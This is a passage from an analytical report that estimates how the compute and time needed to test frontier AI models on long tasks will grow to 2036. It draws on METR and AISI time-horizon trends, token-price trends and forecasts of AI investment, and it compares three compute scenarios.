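| METR, since 2024, larger set of tasks | 89 days | 7.3 to 17 times |

The two estimates since 2024 differ because the tasks changed. METR (2026) thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information on METR's November update. According to that report, the doubling time is about 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

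A larger token budget would make the trend look even faster. For the past year's models, AISI's trend is 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. If it were that much steeper over the whole period, its doubling time would shorten from 4.7 months to about 2.9.

All these figures are becoming less reliable for the most capable models. In a February progress report, METR (2026) says that its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so they can't measure a model that completes nearly all of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

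The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of four months, that shift would move each projected date by only about five months, whereas an error in the doubling time would compound every year. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

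Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate the trend, because at an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The underlying numbers come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. From March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight.

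Logistic curves through the middle of each range put the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves hardly moved, going from about 13 minutes to 16. That supports Naam, though 16 minutes is far below the shortest tasks in the data, and researchers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved.

The benchmark trend still seems the better guide to evaluation compute, because evaluators pay for the tasks in their tests, and those tasks get longer as models solve the old ones. Naam's argument is more relevant to how soon a model that passes the tests could do the same work outside them. If evaluators switch to messier tasks, the right doubling time may be five months or more.

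### What it costs to keep the same number of attempts

To make the same number of attempts each year, an evaluator must increase its budget by the growth factor of tokens per attempt divided by the factor by which token prices fall. If prices fall by a factor of 1.49 a year, the rate at which Epoch AI estimates price-performance improves, budgets must grow by a factor of 2.9 to 5.4 a year at a doubling time of four months, or 1.5 to 2.2 at seven months. CAISI's regular appropriation did not grow in three years.

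A flat budget keeps buying the same number of attempts only if the doubling time is at least 21 months when b is 1.0, or 15 months when b is 0.7. All the doubling times estimated above are much shorter than these thresholds.

The factor of 1.49 allows for inflation, so an agency whose budget doesn't rise with prices gets only 1.45.

The table shows how other assumptions change the yearly growth in budget that an evaluator needs. Each row after the first changes one thing.

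| Assumption | Horizon doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Prices fall 1.49-fold a year | 2.9 to 5.4 times | 1.5 to 2.2 times |
| Tokens rise faster with task length (b = 1.43) | 13 times | 3.7 times |
| Models also grow 1.5-fold a year | 4.3 to 8.1 times | 2.3 to 3.3 times |
| Software also cuts prices threefold a year | 1.0 to 1.8 times | 0.5 to 0.7 times |
| Prices rise 35% a year instead of falling | 5.8 to 11 times | 3.1 to 4.4 times |

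Larger models cost more to run because each token takes more arithmetic. Growth of 1.5-fold a year in active parameters would cancel out all the improvement in hardware. Prices give a rough indication of how large closed models are. In April 2026, output tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much as tokens from the open-weight Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Kimi's maker charges close to cost, so GPT-5.5 probably uses nearly four times as much compute per token.

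The software row is the only one favorable to evaluators, and it's too optimistic. It uses Gundlach and colleagues' threefold figure, which applies to a fixed level of performance, but developers usually use part of such savings to make the newest model larger or lengthen its reasoning. A factor of 1.5 might be more realistic, and would require budgets to grow 1.9- to 3.6-fold a year in the fast case.

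The last row shows the case where token prices follow the 2026 rise in H100 rents. Token prices actually fell that year, but they could follow rents for the largest models if demand for long agent runs keeps growing faster than the supply of chips. High memory prices make this more plausible. Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner* reports that an analyst at the research firm Gartner expects memory to keep server prices high, possibly into 2030.

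### Why the fast case can't last ten years

If horizons kept doubling every four months from one working week, models in 2036 would complete tasks that take a person 21 million years. Even if they doubled every seven months, the figure would be about 2,900 years. With four-month doubling, the budget for 1,000 attempts would grow from $1 million to between $39 billion and $20 trillion.

Nobody could run such a test or would want to. The length of tasks worth testing is limited, because evaluators can split a very long project into shorter parts and test them separately. It is also hard to find out how long a person would need. Paying one engineer $100 an hour to attempt a 2,000-hour task would cost $200,000 and take about a working year.

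The projection therefore caps task length at one working year, which models reach around autumn 2028 if the doubling time is four months. If a week-long task takes a billion tokens, a year-long task of 50 working weeks takes about 15 billion at an exponent of 0.7, 50 billion at 1.0 and 270 billion at 1.43. At $1 per million tokens, one attempt would cost between $15,000 and $270,000.

The projection depends as much on the starting token count as on the exponent b. AISI says week-long work uses billions of tokens, which is consistent with the billion assumed here or a higher figure. But if an hour-long task takes a million tokens and b is 1.0, a year-long task takes only 2 billion tokens, and an attempt costs $2,000.

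An evaluator would probably learn more from several different year-long tasks than from a single five-year one, although the most worrying plans might take several years or involve thousands of cooperating agents. Raising the limit from one year to five would multiply the tokens by five at an exponent of 1.0.

Evaluators can't simply drop their older, shorter tasks, because AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. But keeping these tasks takes little compute. If token use grows in proportion to task length (an exponent of 1.0), forty one-hour tasks use as many tokens as one 40-hour task.

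### How less compute would slow the models

A shortage of compute would make each attempt more expensive, but it would also slow the models that evaluators have to test. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate by how much. In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which need compute too. Since horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that

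future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

where growth means the slope on a logarithmic chart. If that slope halves for compute, it halves for horizons, and the doubling time becomes twice as long.

The researchers checked one step of this with two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families. A fit with one shared slope and a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark explained 91% of the variation. Adjusting for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data raised this to 95%. The researchers don't consider the result decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens a little at the top.

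Under OpenAI's own spending plans, compute growth slows after about 2028. According to the rule, this slowdown would delay 50% reliability on month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033, and 80% reliability by seven years. Higher targets are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

Those dates already look late. If GPT-6 Astra can do a week's work now and horizons double every four months, models will be able to do a month's work around the summer of 2027. The forecast used the older trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months. The rule linking the two growth rates could still hold.

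The projection would fail if AI systems did enough of the research themselves, since its model treats compute as the only bottleneck. Some evidence suggests this has begun. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

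This doesn't refute the rule, because the finding is about training compute, and Anthropic's researchers may also have had more compute for experiments. OpenAI's staff seem to think both compute and coding agents matter. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. But if AI labour can replace much of the compute used in research, a chip shortage would slow progress in models less than it would slow the hardware gains that evaluators rely on.

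### Published forecasts of compute

Epoch AI's chart of the world's capacity to run a fixed model extends a trend of 3.4-fold annual growth to 2032, which would multiply capacity about 1,500 times in six years. If energy efficiency improved 40% a year, AI would need roughly 200 times as much power, or over 4,000 GW, which is more than all the world's power stations produce. The trend will therefore have to slow before 2032 unless chip efficiency improves much faster than it has so far.

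CNAS projected a thousandfold increase over GPT-4's training compute. If compute doubles every seven months, the rate CNAS gives for the largest models, that increase would arrive in early 2029, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023. CNAS thought better algorithms could make the result equivalent to a million times GPT-4's compute. If compute growth slows in the 2030s, it expects that progress could depend heavily on algorithms.

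Limits on spending could end the trend sooner. The compute of leading developers has grown about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI argues that they can keep this up only until they have taken most of the world's supply. After that, if price-performance improves 49% a year, the whole industry's spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year to sustain the trend. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of current world output.

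Banks expect growth in AI spending to slow sharply by 2028. UBS expects AI capital spending of $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. Goldman Sachs expects spending growth at the largest cloud companies to fall from about 100% in 2026 to 54% in 2027 and 12% in 2028, according to Al Bayan's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027*. If price-performance keeps improving 49% a year, both forecasts mean that only 1.6 to 1.7 times as much compute will be sold in 2028 as in 2027.

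Such forecasts have recently been far too low. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* reports that analysts have raised their estimates of five companies' spending in fiscal 2027 by 183% on average, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade. The estimate for Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose from $82 billion to $301 billion.

Spending could also fall. Those five companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a cut within six months. Gartner warned in October that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could lose much of its value by 2030.

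A single quarter of low spending isn't good evidence of a downturn, however. UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* reports that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the planned $50 billion, but that it blamed suppliers for delivering computing capacity late. UBS suggests watching for slower revenue growth at AI developers, idle cloud capacity, and cheaper AI that fails to attract enough new use.

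### Three scenarios to 2036

The scenarios below use the hardware cases from the section on chips and assume an exponent of 1.0. In the power-limited scenario, compute grows 1.6-fold a year because power grows 15% and efficiency 40%. In the falling-investment scenario, companies mostly replace old chips with better ones, and compute grows about 1.26-fold a year. The doubling times are based on Whitfill and colleagues' rule, starting from a doubling time of four months when compute grows fourfold a year.

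| Scenario | Yearly growth in developers' compute | Horizon doubles every | Yearly fall in token prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | 4 times | 4 months | 1.49-fold |
| Power-limited | 1.6 times | 12 months | 1.37-fold |
| Falling investment | 1.26 times | 24 months | 1.2-fold |

The next table gives the results at the end of each year. The time per attempt assumes that the model writes 100 tokens a second and reads 25 tokens for each one it writes. Time counts as the binding limit if one attempt takes longer than four weeks, and money does otherwise. Four weeks is about the longest testing window that evaluators have had recently.

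| Scenario and year | Task length | Tokens per attempt | Cost of 1,000 attempts | Time per attempt | Limit that binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, 2026 | 1 week | 1 billion | $1 million | 4 days | money |
| Continued growth, 2028 | 1 year | 50 billion | $23 million | 223 days | time |
| Continued growth, 2031 | 1 year | 50 billion | $6.8 million | 223 days | time |
| Continued growth, 2036 | 1 year | 50 billion | $0.9 million | 223 days | time |
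| Power-limited, 2028 | 4 weeks | 4 billion | $2.1 million | 18 days | money, through chip rents |
| Power-limited, 2031 | 32 weeks | 32 billion | $6.6 million | 142 days | time |
| Power-limited, 2036 | 1 year | 50 billion | $2.1 million | 223 days | time |
| Falling investment, 2028 | 2 weeks | 2 billion | $1.4 million | 9 days | money |
| Falling investment, 2031 | 6 weeks | 5.7 billion | $2.3 million | 25 days | money |
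| Falling investment, 2036 | 32 weeks | 32 billion | $5.2 million | 142 days | time |

Under continued growth, the cost peaks in about 2028 and then falls, because tasks stop getting longer while hardware keeps improving. By 2036, $1 million buys slightly more year-long attempts than it buys week-long ones today. This requires only about two years of fourfold growth in compute, which is much more plausible than ten years of it.

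The peak would still be a serious problem for outsiders. The $23 million bill for one model would be four times what the "equipped" version of CAISI would spend on compute in a year. With an exponent of 0.7 the bill would be about $7 million, and with 1.43 about $120 million. These sums are small for a developer. An attempt in 2028 would cost $23,000, as much as an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of usage already uses in a day at list prices.

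Spending more does little to shorten an attempt. The developer may have released several newer models by the end of a 223-day attempt. Even if the model reads 100 tokens for each one it writes, the attempt takes 57 days, which is still too long. Evaluators who can't start during training may have to test year-long projects in pieces, and could then miss failures that build up slowly.

The Blackwell chips that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025 could run 1,000 attempts of 50 billion tokens each in about five minutes with a model like Kimi K2.6, so a chip shortage still affects these tests mainly through prices. If power shortages kept the price of a million tokens at $1 until 2031, the bill for 2031 in the power-limited scenario would be $32 million instead of $6.6 million.

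In the falling-investment scenario, idle chips could make token prices fall faster than the table assumes. If they halved prices, 1,000 attempts would cost $0.7 million in 2028, less than today. But developers with shrinking revenue might also donate less compute, and philanthropists whose wealth comes from technology shares might give less. UBS thinks delays and mergers are more likely than a collapse, and its forecast for 2028 looks more like the power-limited scenario.

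Slower growth in compute also gives evaluators more time to build long tasks and pay people to attempt them. If developers release new models less often, each result stays useful for longer. Existing models still need testing, because people keep finding better ways to use them and falling prices make their abilities available to more people.

Both slowdowns in the table begin immediately, so the table probably overstates how much they would help evaluators. Electricity seems more likely to limit compute growth towards the end of the decade. If the present pace lasted until the end of 2028, models would reach year-long tasks before compute growth slowed, and each attempt would require the same 50 billion tokens in every scenario.

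The table omits the most expensive combination for evaluators, in which AI systems speed up research enough that horizons keep doubling every four months while hardware improves only 1.2-fold a year. In that case, 1,000 attempts would cost $35 million in 2028, $20 million in 2031 and still $8 million in 2036. METR's findings at Anthropic make it plausible that horizons will grow quickly without faster growth in training compute, and TSMC's published plans make it plausible that hardware will improve slowly.
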